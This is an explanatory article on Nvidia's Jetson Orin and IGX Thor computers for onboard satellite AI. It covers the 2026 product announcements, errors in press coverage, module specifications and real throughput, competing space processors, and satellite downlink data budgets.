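# Nvidia IGX Thor and Jetson Orin for onboard satellite AI

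## What Nvidia announced for satellites in 2026

On March 16, 2026, Nvidia presented Jetson Orin and IGX Thor as parts of a wider range of computers for space, and it rearranged that range on December 1. Both are small enough to fit inside an observation or communications satellite, where they run AI models on data from the satellite's sensors. The satellite can then send down a result, such as the position and outline of a wildfire, without some or all of the images behind it.

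### Basic terms

Nvidia markets Jetson Orin and IGX Thor to satellite builders for inference, which means running a trained AI model on new data, for instance to map the clouds in a new photograph. Developers first train the model by running large amounts of example data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until the outputs are good enough. Inference on one image takes far less computing than training did, so a small computer can do it.

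A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with many small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers developed it to draw images on screens. Neural networks, the models behind nearly all current AI, need the same sort of bulk multiplication and addition, so a GPU usually runs them much faster than a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs.

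Most imaging satellites fly in low Earth orbit (LEO), which extends to about 2,000 km above the surface, and circle the planet in roughly one and a half to two hours. They send their data to the ground over the downlink, a radio or laser link to a ground station. Onboard processing means computing on the satellite that collected the data, before it transmits anything. In *Space Computing*, the product page for the range as it stood before December, Nvidia argued that sensors in space produce more data than operators can practically send down, and that inference in orbit cuts the wait for a result from hours to minutes. The shorter wait also depends on communications, because a satellite that has finished its analysis still needs a ground station or relay satellite in reach to deliver the result.

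Satellite designers work within limits on size, weight and power (SWaP). Extra mass makes a launch more expensive, and the solar panels and batteries limit how much electricity a computer can draw. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which is harder to shed in a vacuum than in air. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that "in space, there's no convection, there's just radiation" (Shein, 2026, *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers*). Huang was talking about large data centers in orbit, but the same physics applies to a hand-sized computer.

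Jetson Orin and IGX Thor are commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware, meaning that Nvidia did not design them for space. COTS parts tend to be cheaper and several generations newer than space-grade electronics. Their manufacturers do not normally guarantee how they behave under radiation, so whoever puts them on a satellite has to find out.

### The four products of March

Huang introduced the range at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, in San Jose, California. In a press release that day, Nvidia (2026) described four products. One is for orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry data-center-class computers. Two are for use aboard ordinary spacecraft, and one is for use on the ground.

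| Product | Where it runs | Nvidia's stated purpose | Availability in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-1 Vera Rubin Module | Orbital data centers | Running large language models and other very large models in space; processing heavy data streams from instruments in real time | "At a later date" |
| IGX Thor | Aboard spacecraft | "Mission-critical" work: processing sensor data locally, with functional safety, secure boot and autonomous operation | At once |
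| Jetson Orin | Aboard spacecraft with tight SWaP limits | Processing vision, navigation and sensor data in real time | At once |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | On the ground | Analyzing large archives of satellite imagery | At once |

The IGX Thor row includes two terms from industrial computing, functional safety and secure boot. Functional safety covers the features that let a machine detect its own faults and move to a safe state. Secure boot means that the computer starts only software with a valid cryptographic signature. Nvidia mentioned neither for Jetson Orin, which it promoted for compactness and low energy use. The two descriptions otherwise overlap a good deal. Nvidia says both computers process sensor data on the spacecraft and make better use of the downlink, so a reader would struggle to choose between them from the release alone.

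The release's performance comparisons don't help with that choice because they cover only the other two products, not IGX Thor or Jetson Orin. Nvidia said the Rubin GPU in the Space-1 module has up to 25 times the AI computing power of its H100, an earlier data center GPU, for inference in space. It said the ground-based RTX PRO 6000 has up to 100 times the speed of older CPU-based systems that process imagery in batches. Both figures are the vendor's maximums.

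"Available" in March meant that a customer could buy a Jetson Orin or IGX Thor module, a small board with a processor, memory and power regulation that plugs into a larger carrier board. Nvidia leaves it to other companies to turn the module into a flight computer by adding the carrier board, an enclosure, shielding, cooling and the circuits that detect faults and restart the machine.

In a technical post of December 1, Nvidia (2026) said that its hardware was first used for AI in orbit in 2018. The March announcement grouped three products that customers could already order into a range for space, and added a fourth that they could not order at the time. The release does not mention radiation, so it gives no evidence on whether the small computers can withstand the space environment.

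### The partners, and what they named

Nvidia listed six companies as users of its computing platforms: Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications, Planet Labs PBC, Sophia Space and Starcloud. All except Axiom Space supplied a quotation for the release.

Two of the five named Jetson Orin. Mina Mitry, chief executive of Kepler, which is building a communications network in orbit, said the company uses it to manage and route data across its satellites. Rob DeMillo of Sophia Space described a plan to build Jetson Orin into modular, passively cooled computers on which customers can run their own applications in space. Baiju Bhatt of Aetherflux named the Space-1 module. Will Marshall of Planet, which photographs the Earth every day, referred more generally to Nvidia's "accelerated platform from space to ground" and to Nvidia's CorrDiff family of AI models. Philip Johnston of Starcloud talked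 about orbital data centers without naming any hardware.

Jetson Orin was the only one of the two onboard computers that any of the quoted partners mentioned using. This does not prove that IGX Thor had no customers in space, because companies write such quotations for publicity and may well use a product without mentioning it.

The list grew after March. Nvidia's product page from before December named eight partners for orbital data centers: Axiom Space, Cowboy Space Corporation, Firefly Aerospace, Kepler, Muon Space, Sophia Space, Starcloud and Vast. The page lists Kepler and Sophia Space under the Space-1 module, although their own statements in March were about Jetson Orin, so an Nvidia partner list is poor evidence of which computer a company flies.

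### Two errors in the press coverage

Nvidia describes Space-1 as a tightly integrated combination of CPU and GPU, and lists IGX Thor and Jetson Orin as separate platforms. The two smaller computers cannot be parts of Space-1, because customers could buy them in March but could not buy Space-1. Several reports wrongly treated them as part of the module. Shein wrote that Space-1 "includes the IGX Thor and Jetson Orin platforms", and Gülen (2026) had written much the same a day earlier. The mistake probably goes back to the summary at the top of the press release, which names all three in one sentence. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) correctly introduced the two smaller platforms with the word "separately".

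The 25-fold gain over the H100 applies to the Rubin GPU, a data center part. Anyone who believes that Space-1 contains Jetson Orin can easily credit Jetson Orin with that gain instead.

The other error is the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) that six commercial space companies "are understood to have already deployed the platform", which appears in a paragraph about the new module. Nvidia had said only that the six were using its platforms, in the plural, across orbital and ground environments. A company that analyzes images on Nvidia GPUs on the ground would fit that description. Further down, the same article gives the correct version and notes that the module has no release date. Payload's *Nvidia announces new hardware to unlock orbital data centers* likewise described Space-1 as not yet commercially available, and pointed to IGX Thor and Jetson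 Orin as the hardware for near-term missions.

### The range after December 1

Nvidia's satellite range changed most at the top. In August Nvidia (2026) announced that SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, planned to base its first Starmind satellite on an adapted Vera Rubin NVL72, a data center rack. On December 1, at a GTC event in Washington, Nvidia presented the design as Kyber Galaxy, developed jointly with SpaceX. It has the rack's 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and Nvidia is aiming for a third of the rack's mass and volume. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) pointed out that this target covers only the computing package, not the solar arrays and radiators the spacecraft also needs. Nvidia projects peak performance of up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion operations a second, in a low-precision number format. GeekRadar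 found no published result for sustained performance. Nvidia is targeting a launch in 2027. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had given the fourth quarter of that year in an August post that KOCPC reproduced.

It is unclear whether Kyber Galaxy replaces Space-1. Nvidia's current product page offers Kyber Galaxy for orbital data centers and no longer lists Space-1, but it does not announce a replacement or a cancellation. The August release on Starmind did not mention Space-1 either. The module may survive under the new name. Nvidia says that Kyber Galaxy comes in two classes, NVL72 and NVL4, and if the number counts GPUs in both cases, the smaller one has four. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in March that the press release for Space-1 did not give the number of processors, but StorageReview's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok* (2026) reproduced a slide from that month that showed it as a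 four-GPU module. This suggests a connection, but Nvidia has not confirmed one.

Nvidia changed less at the lower end of its range. It still offers Jetson and IGX Thor for processing aboard the satellite, and describes them in nearly the same words as in March. Jetson Orin handles vision, navigation and sensor data in real time, and IGX Thor brings "next-generation AI compute and real-time reasoning to remote sensing". Nvidia also added GeoNeMo, a software toolkit for geographic data, and widened the choice of computers for the ground. Nvidia calls Kyber Galaxy "space-qualified" but does not use that term for the Jetson and IGX modules, which it describes as "built for the edge", meaning for computing close to the source of the data. On the earlier page it had called Jetson Orin "spacecraft-ready", without citing a test.

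The December page also lists five companies that build computers around the small modules. Aitech, EDGX and WOLF use versions of Jetson Orin. EIZO uses Jetson Thor, a sibling of IGX Thor in the Jetson line, and Aethero offers a computer with either Jetson Thor or Orin. Not all of this is satellite hardware. Nvidia describes the EIZO and WOLF products as boards for surveillance, uncrewed vehicles and rugged embedded computing, and mentions no spacecraft in either entry. Nvidia also named other Jetson users in December. *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) lists Loft Orbital alongside Aethero. According to the AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's technical post, Planet has Jetson Orin on its Pelican satellites and plans to use Jetson Thor in the next generation.

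IGX Thor is again missing from these examples, nine months after Nvidia added it to its space range in March. Its one named developer for space is Aitech, which has IGX Thor evaluation boards and modules, according to Defense Advancement's *Aitech integrates NVIDIA IGX Thor into space AI systems*. Aitech can use them for design, integration and hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect the real computer to a simulation of the system it will serve. This work takes place on the ground, early in the development of a flight computer. "Thor" in a headline about satellites may refer to either of two products, and IGX Thor has fewer known users than the other.

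## The Jetson Orin and Thor modules

Nvidia's data sheets show that Jetson Orin and IGX Thor are computers of very different sizes, although its announcements describe them in similar words. The Orin NX, the smallest module covered here, is smaller than a credit card and can run on 10 watts (W). IGX Thor has eight times as much memory and draws up to 130 W. "Jetson Orin" and "Thor" are both family names, so a satellite builder needs to know which module a performance figure refers to.

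### What is on a module

Each module is built around a system on a chip (SoC), a single piece of silicon that holds the CPU, the GPU and several more specialized processors. The 16 GB version of the Orin NX has eight Arm CPU cores and a GPU with 1,024 general arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, and 32 tensor cores (Nvidia, 2026). Tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and these multiplications make up most of a neural network's computation.

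The Orin chips also have a deep learning accelerator (DLA), a fixed-function circuit that runs the standard layers of convolutional networks, which are commonly used to find things in images. A programmable vision accelerator does more conventional image processing at low power. Other circuits clean up raw camera data and compress pictures and video.

All these processors share one pool of memory, so the GPU can work on an image the CPU has prepared without copying it to a separate card. The AGX Orin modules have 64 GB of built-in flash storage, but the Orin NX and Thor need an external drive, which the builder of a flight computer must also choose and protect. Regulators on the board convert the incoming supply, which can be 5 to 20 volts on the Orin NX, to the voltages the chips need.

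Suppose that a network is looking for buildings in an image tile of 512 by 512 pixels. Its earlier layers have turned the tile into 64 maps, each of which records how strongly some feature, such as an edge, appears at each point. The next layer has to turn these into 64 new maps:

1. The CPU queues the job and passes the GPU the memory addresses of the maps and of the layer's weights, the numbers that training has fixed.
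2. The GPU copies a patch of the maps, and the weights, from main memory into small, fast memory next to its cores.
3. For each point on each new map, the tensor cores take the surrounding 3-by-3 square in all 64 old maps, multiply those 576 values by 576 weights, and add up the products.
4. The CUDA cores apply a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and round the result to 8 bits.
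5. The GPU writes the new maps to main memory, where the following layer will read them.

This layer has 16.8 million output values and needs about 19 billion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. At one byte per value, the GPU must read about 17 MB and write another 17 MB. It can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the layer takes.

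### The modules compared

Nvidia states throughput in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), or TFLOPS when the operations use floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. INT8 means 8-bit whole numbers and FP4 means 4-bit floating-point numbers. Error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits to memory so the hardware can detect and repair flipped bits. The AGX Orin figures below come from a data sheet by Nvidia (2023), and the Jetson Thor figures from one by Nvidia (2026).

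| Module | GPU generation | Memory and bandwidth | ECC | Power | Temperature limits | Headline throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX 16GB | Ampere | 16 GB, 102 GB/s | None listed | 10–25 W, or 40 W in "super" mode | −25 to 105 °C in the chip | 100 TOPS, sparse INT8 (157 in "super" mode) |
| AGX Orin 64GB | Ampere | 64 GB, about 205 GB/s | None listed | 15–60 W | −25 to 80 °C at the plate | 275 TOPS, sparse INT8 |
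| AGX Orin Industrial | Ampere | 64 GB, about 205 GB/s | Yes | 15–75 W | −40 to 85 °C at the plate | 248 TOPS, sparse INT8 |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | Blackwell | 128 GB, 273 GB/s | "Alt-link ECC" | 70–130 W | Up to 80 °C at the plate; −25 to 115 °C in the chip | 2,070 TFLOPS, sparse FP4 |
| IGX Thor (T5000) | Blackwell | 128 GB, 273 GB/s | "Full DRAM ECC" | 40–130 W | "Extended", no figures in the data sheet | 2,070 TFLOPS, sparse FP4 |

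The AGX Orin's memory bandwidth is 205 GB/s because its memory connection is twice as wide as the Orin NX's and runs at the same clock speed. The larger modules release heat through a metal plate. The AGX Orin's temperature limit is measured at that plate, while the Orin NX's is measured inside the chip, so the Orin NX does not necessarily tolerate more heat than the AGX Orin.

The AGX Orin Industrial is sturdier than the standard module but has a tenth less throughput. Nvidia's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* lists an operating life of ten years instead of five, resin under the components to protect against shock and vibration, and production until 2033 instead of 2030. It also lists satellites among the intended uses.

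In *Feasibility of a COTS GPU-Based On-board AI Platform for Robotic Space Missions*, Sewtz and Lampariello (2025) of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) favored the AGX Orin Industrial because its ECC memory helps protect against bit flips caused by radiation. They kept the 8 GB Orin NX, which has no comparable memory protection, as a fallback in case the larger module was too big, heavy or hot for the spacecraft. A small satellite may well face the same trade-off, since Nvidia lists no ECC for either Orin NX version.

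### The products called Thor

Nvidia uses the name Thor in three product lines: Jetson Thor for robots, IGX Thor for industrial and medical machines, and DRIVE AGX Thor for cars. DRIVE AGX Thor has a version of the chip called Thor-X, for which Nvidia quotes up to 1,000 INT8 TOPS and 2,000 FP4 TFLOPS. These ratings are close enough to Jetson Thor's that a reader could easily confuse the two.

The model number alone doesn't always identify the product line, because there is both a Jetson T5000 and an IGX T5000. The Jetson T4000 is a smaller module with 64 GB of memory and no listed ECC. Nvidia has also announced T3000 modules in both lines and a Jetson T2000, and expects the Jetson T3000 and T2000 in the first quarter of 2027.

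The largest IGX product is the T7000, a board of about 24 by 20 cm that can take a separate RTX PRO graphics card. Nvidia rates the combination at up to 5,581 FP4 TFLOPS, but the card can draw 300 W on top of the module's 130 W. The 2,070 TFLOPS figure in the table is for the module alone, which is more plausible for a small satellite.

The two T5000 modules fit the same carrier board and run the same software versions. Nvidia says they are equally fast, even though IGX checks all of its memory with ECC. Nvidia presents full memory ECC as an industrial feature of IGX, which suggests that the "Alt-link ECC" on the Jetson version protects less. IGX also has up to ten years of hardware availability and security updates.

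The main addition is functional safety. The Thor chip contains what Nvidia calls a Functional Safety Island, a redundant set of processors with their own memory, power supply and clocks that monitor the rest of the chip. A separate safety microcontroller on the carrier board also monitors the chip. A company that designs its own carrier board for the IGX T5000 would have to add that microcontroller itself.

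Nvidia lists secure boot for the Orin NX and the AGX Orin Industrial as well as for IGX, although its March release mentioned the feature only for IGX.

These features are not radiation hardening, which means changing a chip's circuits or manufacturing so that radiation does less harm, and proving it in tests. In its safety brief for IGX, Nvidia applies ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, and IEC 61508, a standard for industrial equipment, but cites no radiation test. ECC can repair a flipped bit in memory, but it cannot correct a GPU's computing error or stop radiation from slowly damaging transistors. The Safety Island is on the same chip as the GPU, so a destructive short circuit could disable both. Secure boot can refuse to start corrupted software, but something else must then supply a good copy.

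These features are still useful in orbit because many radiation faults are temporary, and a computer that detects one can restart before it sends bad results to the ground. Even so, Sewtz and Lampariello planned to supervise their Jetson with a separate radiation-hardened processor, whichever module they chose.

### Why the headline figures mislead

The headline performance figures for Orin and Thor apply to sparse models. Developers make a model sparse by setting some of its weights to zero in a regular pattern, which lets the tensor cores skip part of the work and run up to twice as fast. Nvidia says this need not reduce accuracy, but developers have to adapt and retest the model to check. The Orin NX 16GB is rated at 100 TOPS for a sparse model and 50 TOPS for an ordinary, or dense, one.

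Nvidia also quotes Thor's performance in a smaller number format, 4-bit floating point (FP4). Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, so Thor groups 16 or 32 values under a shared scale factor to cover a useful range. Some models work well with this and others lose accuracy. Orin's tensor cores do not support FP4, so the fairest comparison is at 8 bits. Thor's 2,070 TFLOPS falls to 517 for dense models at 8 bits, and the rating is the same for floating-point numbers and integers.

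| Module | Headline rating | Dense 8-bit TOPS | Power limit | Dense 8-bit TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX 16GB | 100 | 50 | 25 W | 2.0 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 275 | 138 | 60 W | 2.3 |
| AGX Orin Industrial | 248 | 124 | 75 W | 1.7 |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | 2,070 | 517 | 130 W | 4.0 |
| IGX Thor (T5000) | 2,070 | 517 | 130 W | 4.0 |

Nvidia published the dense figure for AGX Orin 64GB. The dense figure for the Industrial version is half its sparse rating, and the one for IGX Thor is the Jetson Thor figure, since Nvidia rates the two alike. Thor is 7.5 times as fast as AGX Orin 64GB by the headline numbers, but about 3.7 times as fast in the same number format and about 1.7 times as fast per watt. A satellite with only 20 W for computing cannot use IGX Thor, because the lowest power Nvidia lists for it is 40 W.

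The Orin totals also include the DLA, which accounts for two fifths of the Orin NX's rating. A model that the DLA cannot run can use only the GPU's share, about 30 dense TOPS on the Orin NX. Thor's rating covers only its tensor cores.

Memory speed narrows the gap further. For the example layer, the Orin NX's GPU needs at least 0.64 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.33 to move the data, while Thor needs at least 0.04 and 0.12. Thor's arithmetic rating is 17 times as high, but it finishes the layer only about five times as fast because it spends most of that time waiting for memory. Good software can keep some of the maps in fast memory between layers, so a complete network may do better than this.

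Nvidia rates the coming T3000 at 865 FP4 TFLOPS, well under half of the T5000's rating, but gives it the same memory bandwidth. It says the two run language and vision-language models at similar speeds, which also suggests that memory bandwidth limits how fast these models run. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the part of several robot-control models that generates movements. When that part produced one sequence at a time, memory speed was the limit on both Orin and Thor. Arithmetic became the limit on Orin at about six sequences at once, while memory was still the limit on Thor at 20.

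*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimated the minimum time a control model would take to run on Thor and on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card that can draw 575 W. The estimate adds up the longer of the arithmetic time and the data transfer time for each block of the model. It comes to 340 milliseconds for Thor and 108 for the desktop card. The paper lists Thor as having slightly more arithmetic throughput, but the desktop card's memory is more than six times as fast. The real time on Thor could be a good deal longer than estimated, because the desktop card took 225 milliseconds when the researchers measured it.

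Measured speeds for Orin and Thor on the same model are hard to find. In HotHardware's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Tested*, a reviewer ran Nvidia's benchmark on a Thor developer kit but could not get it to run on an Orin kit. Thor produced nearly 80 tokens (word fragments) per second with Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, and 12 with a 70-billion-weight model. The 80-token figure is probably the total for several requests served together, because at 4 bits per weight the model takes up about 16 GB, and Thor can read that much only 17 times a second. In an object-detection test closer to satellite work, Thor beat an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card.

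For AGX Orin, *EdgeReasoning* (2025) reports 6.6 tokens per second with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, at about 78 joules per question. The models and test conditions differ too much to derive a speedup from these results. Nvidia has compared the larger IGX systems, each with a separate graphics card. The Thor system had 2.5 times the rated computing power of the older one, but it ran most of the models Nvidia listed 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast.

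Lowering the power can also waste energy. *Pagoda* (2025) describes an AGX Orin that processed a batch of 32 inputs with BERT, an older language model, in 1.9 seconds at 62.2 W. With its clocks turned far down, it drew 15.6 W but took 16.7 seconds. The fast run used about 119 joules and the slow one about 260. The researchers chose this extreme setting themselves, and Nvidia's standard low-power modes may be more efficient. Still, a satellite that can supply 60 W and remove the heat for a short time may save energy by working fast and then switching the module off.

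### Rival processors

Space-grade processors are far slower than the Jetson modules. The RAD750 from BAE Systems has one core that runs at up to 200 MHz, and the GR740 has four at 250 MHz. Each draws only a few watts. Even if every GR740 core completed one operation per clock tick, the example layer would take about 19 seconds, compared with less than a millisecond on an Orin NX. Sewtz and Lampariello compare such processors to commercial CPUs of the early 2000s. The advantage of space-grade processors is their proven record in harsh radiation, which matters most for the computer that keeps the spacecraft operating. They also work well alongside a Jetson. The hardened processor in the DLR design is a GR740, which restarts the Jetson if it stops responding.

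Intel's Myriad chips are commercial vision processors that use much less power than any Jetson. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) reports that the Myriad 2 and Myriad X draw about 1.5 to 2 W, compared with 5 to 15 W for older Jetsons. The European Space Agency flew a Myriad 2 on its Φ-sat-1 satellite in 2020 to screen out cloudy images. According to *Towards Employing FPGA and ASIP Acceleration to Enable Onboard AI/ML* (2025), Ubotica sells a board that gives satellite developers access to the same chip. A Myriad may be enough for one small image model on a shoebox-sized satellite. A Jetson is easier to justify for larger models or for running several at once.

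EdgeCortix, a Japanese chip company, advertises 60 TOPS at 8 bits and about 8 W for its SAKURA-II accelerator. That is 7.5 TOPS per watt, nearly twice Thor's figure. This overstates SAKURA-II's advantage, because its power figure excludes the separate host processor it needs, while Nvidia's power limits include the CPU. Developers also have to convert their models with EdgeCortix's compiler, so software written for Nvidia GPUs does not run on it unchanged.

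The most established alternative is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire by loading a new configuration. Two papers disagree about how hard FPGAs are to develop for, and each favors the hardware its authors work with. *Hardware-Aware Deployment of Joint SAR Compression and Despeckling on FPGA* (2026) argues that FPGAs remain the preferred choice where power is limited and the mission needs radiation tolerance, and that tools such as AMD's Vitis AI have made them much easier to program. Sewtz and Lampariello argue that FPGAs still require specialized development and take longer to deploy, while Jetson developers can use widely known tools.

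A direct comparison favors the Jetson on programming effort. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Francesconi and colleagues (2026) tested a model that compares satellite images from before and after a disaster and marks damaged buildings. They tried it on an AGX Orin limited to 30 W and on AMD's Versal, which combines programmable logic with ready-made AI circuits. The basic version ran on both chips with little loss of accuracy.

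Misaligned images, which are common on a satellite with imperfect positioning, were harder to handle. The researchers added a step to estimate and correct the offset. With this step, the detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 57.8 to 49.4 when they shifted one image by 400 pixels. This version could not run on the Versal's AI engine, which supports only a fixed list of operations. The best version that did run there scored 29.2 at the same shift. A team with enough time and FPGA expertise could perhaps build the missing operations in the programmable logic.

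The version with the correction step lost 3.24 points on the Jetson AGX Orin, and Goudemant and colleagues attributed this to a bug in their port.

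## Why satellites collect more data than they can send down

Whether a satellite needs any of these processors depends partly on how much data its sensors collect and how much its radio can send. A camera can run for as long as it has light, power and free storage. The radio can reach the ground directly only while a ground station is in view, about ten minutes at most per pass. Some satellites record far more than they can transmit, but others, such as Europe's Sentinel-2, record about as much as they can transmit.

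### From the sensor to the ground station

A camera's data rate depends on the width of the strip it photographs (the swath), the size of a pixel on the ground, the number of color bands and the number of bits per band. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the data.

The satellite keeps its images in flash memory until it can transmit them. According to NASA, each SkySat imaging satellite has 360 GB of storage, plus a spare of the same size, and a radio that transmits at up to 580 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Transmitting 360 GB at that speed would take 83 minutes of contact, or about ten eight-minute passes.

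Satellites have little contact time with ground stations. Wu and Zhou (2025), in *Near-realtime Earth Observation Via Starlink LEO Satellite Constellation*, count four to six ten-minute windows a day between a satellite and any one station. Stations near the poles offer more contact time because they allow a downlink on every orbit, according to *Trabant* (2025). Satellites also compete for antennas. *Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling Models* (2026) assumes that each station can serve only one satellite at a time and needs a gap before starting on the next.

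A radio's speed depends on its signal strength and the width of its frequency band. Operators need a license to transmit, so they cannot simply use a wider band. Many imaging satellites use the X-band, where the part reserved for Earth observation is 375 MHz wide. A satellite can send two signals over the same frequencies if they have opposite polarizations. Planet's small Dove satellites reached a peak of 1.8 Gbit/s this way (Planet, 2021). The radio adjusts its speed to the distance from the ground station, so the average over a pass is lower. In 2026 Planet described a newer radio that uses the higher-frequency Ka-band to send up to 10 Gbit/s to its ground stations.

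Operators without their own antennas can rent time on someone else's. Payload's *Impact of In-Space Relay Networks on Ground Station as a Service* gives a starting rate of about $3 a minute in the S- and X-bands. At that rate, an eight-minute pass would cost $24, or 40 cents per gigabyte on a 1 Gbit/s link. A fast link may cost much more, because Amazon's cloud business, AWS, prices signals of 54 MHz and wider separately. Nvidia gives no prices to support its claim that sending down all the data would be uneconomical.

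### The data budget

The share of its data that a satellite can send down is:

share sent = (downlink rate × contact time) ÷ (sensor rate × imaging time)

A hypothetical satellite camera photographs a swath 20 km wide at 1 m per pixel, so each line of the image has 20,000 pixels. The satellite moves over the ground at 7 km/s, so it records 7,000 lines, or 140 million pixels, per second. With four color bands of 12 bits each, the camera produces about 6.7 Gbit/s.

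One orbit takes 95 minutes, and the camera runs for 10% of that time, collecting about 3.8 terabits (Tbit). A single eight-minute pass at 1 Gbit/s sends down 0.48 Tbit, about one eighth of the data.

Ordinary compression greatly reduces the amount of data to send down. According to eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2*, that satellite compresses 1.3 Gbit/s of camera data to 450 Mbit/s, a factor of 2.9, with a small loss of detail. The table applies the same factor to the example.

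| Case | Data to send per orbit | Link capacity per orbit | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, one station | 3.83 Tbit | 0.48 Tbit | 13% |
| Compressed, one station | 1.33 Tbit | 0.48 Tbit | 36% |
| Compressed, two stations | 1.33 Tbit | 0.96 Tbit | 72% |
| Compressed, one station, half the images discarded on board | 0.66 Tbit | 0.48 Tbit | 72% |
| Uncompressed, one station, 10 Gbit/s radio | 3.83 Tbit | 4.8 Tbit | 100% |

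Discarding half the images on board has the same effect as adding a second ground station, but it only makes sense if half the images are useless, for instance because clouds cover them. The last row optimistically assumes that the radio holds its peak speed for the whole pass, but it shows how much the shortfall depends on the radio.

In the uncompressed case with one slow link, the satellite has 3.35 Tbit of unsent data left over after each orbit. At this rate, the 1 TB recorder that *OrbitTransit* (2026) assumes in its simulations would fill in less than four hours. The operator would then have to delete images or take fewer of them.

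### What the Sentinels send down

The European Space Agency (ESA) publishes a data budget for the Copernicus satellites, based on measured downlink times. Sentinel-2 takes pictures in 13 color bands, and Sentinel-1 uses radar, which also works at night and through clouds.

| Average for one satellite | Sentinel-2 (optical) | Sentinel-1 (radar) |
|---|---|---|
| Downlink rate | 560 Mbit/s | 560 Mbit/s |
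| X-band contact per orbit | 9.45 minutes | 11.87 minutes |
| "GdG" contact per orbit | 12.45 minutes | 11.56 minutes |
| Data sent per orbit | 0.74 Tbit | 0.79 Tbit |
| Data sent per day | 1.3 TB | 1.4 TB |

ESA does not explain "GdG", but it probably refers to the laser relay. According to ESA's *Data flow*, Sentinel-2 transmits either to X-band stations in Italy, Spain and Svalbard or by laser to geostationary satellites, which pass the data on. These satellites orbit as fast as the Earth turns, so they stay above the same place and remain visible from low orbit for long periods.

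At the compressed rate of 450 Mbit/s, 0.74 Tbit is enough for about 27 minutes of imaging per orbit. Sentinel-2 photographs land and coasts but skips most of the ocean, so the link can probably carry everything the mission plans to record. Without compression, it could carry only about a third of those images.

Two published claims that make Sentinel-2 look much worse off may rest on uncompressed data volumes. *OrbitChain* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sentinel-2 generates 2.7 TB a day, of which its stations can download only 1 TB. The ratio between those numbers is close to the satellite's compression factor, so they may well describe the same data before and after compression, in which case they do not show a shortfall. eoPortal gives a figure of 1.6 terabytes per orbit, which is more than five times what the satellite's memory can hold. If that should read terabits, it comes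 to about 2.9 TB a day, again close to the uncompressed volume.

Processing data can also increase its volume, according to ESA's figures. One Sentinel-2 satellite yields about 1.1 TB a day of minimally processed data. Processing on the ground turns this into 2.8 TB of images in which each pixel has a map position, and the next level of processing produces another 4.0 TB. A satellite that sent down these finished images would need a faster link than one that sent the minimally processed data. Onboard processing saves link capacity only if the satellite discards images or sends something much smaller in their place, such as a list of ships.

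### Estimates for other satellites

Some sensors produce much more data than the Sentinels. *OrbitTransit* cites reports of 3.9 to 7 TB a day per sensor or satellite. Sending 7 TB at 1 Gbit/s would take more than 15 hours, but a satellite with one eight-minute pass per orbit has only about two hours a day to send data. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) repeats an estimate from earlier research that ground stations receive only 2% of the data that satellites capture. That may be true of some satellites, but it is not true of the Sentinels.

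Li and colleagues simulated five constellations over 24 hours. Even after the satellites discarded half their data, none of the constellations could send down all of the remaining half. The simulation's assumptions make this result pessimistic. It used ten ground stations in the most populated areas, although polar stations would have been in contact with many of these satellites more often. It also applied Sentinel-2's data volume to every constellation, including Starlink, which carries internet traffic.

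Planet's own figures are more encouraging. In 2021 it reported sending down 500 GB per satellite per day. It had the ground network to do this, with 16 station sites shown in APNIC's *Behind the network that images the whole world every day* (2022). Typical capacity is far lower, at hundreds of megabytes to a few gigabytes per pass according to *Trabant*, compared with 60 GB in the example above. A shortfall is therefore most likely on a small satellite with a high-resolution camera, a weak radio and access to few stations.

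### Where the delay comes from

Even when the link can carry everything, an image may arrive too late to be useful. The satellite can't send it until a ground station is in range, and may first have to send older images or wait for a free antenna. Computers on the ground then have to turn the data into a usable product.

In Li and colleagues' simulation, more than half of the waits between contacts lasted at least an hour. This again reflects the choice of stations, but a single polar station would also leave a gap lasting most of an orbit. ESA aims to publish urgent products within three hours of the observation and the rest, including all Sentinel-2 products, within 24 hours. According to *OrbitTransit*, wildfire detection typically needs an answer within 20 to 30 minutes, while three hours is acceptable for long-term monitoring.

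*Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (Hu, Alhassan and Iqbal, 2026) estimates how much time processing in orbit would save. Its simulation had eight imaging satellites and three ground stations, in Svalbard, Antarctica and Winnipeg. Each satellite took an average of 400 scenes a day. A raw scene was 2 GB, and the result of analyzing it was 20 MB. The satellites either sent the raw scenes to the ground at 1.2 Gbit/s or passed them by laser to nearby computing satellites, which sent down the results.

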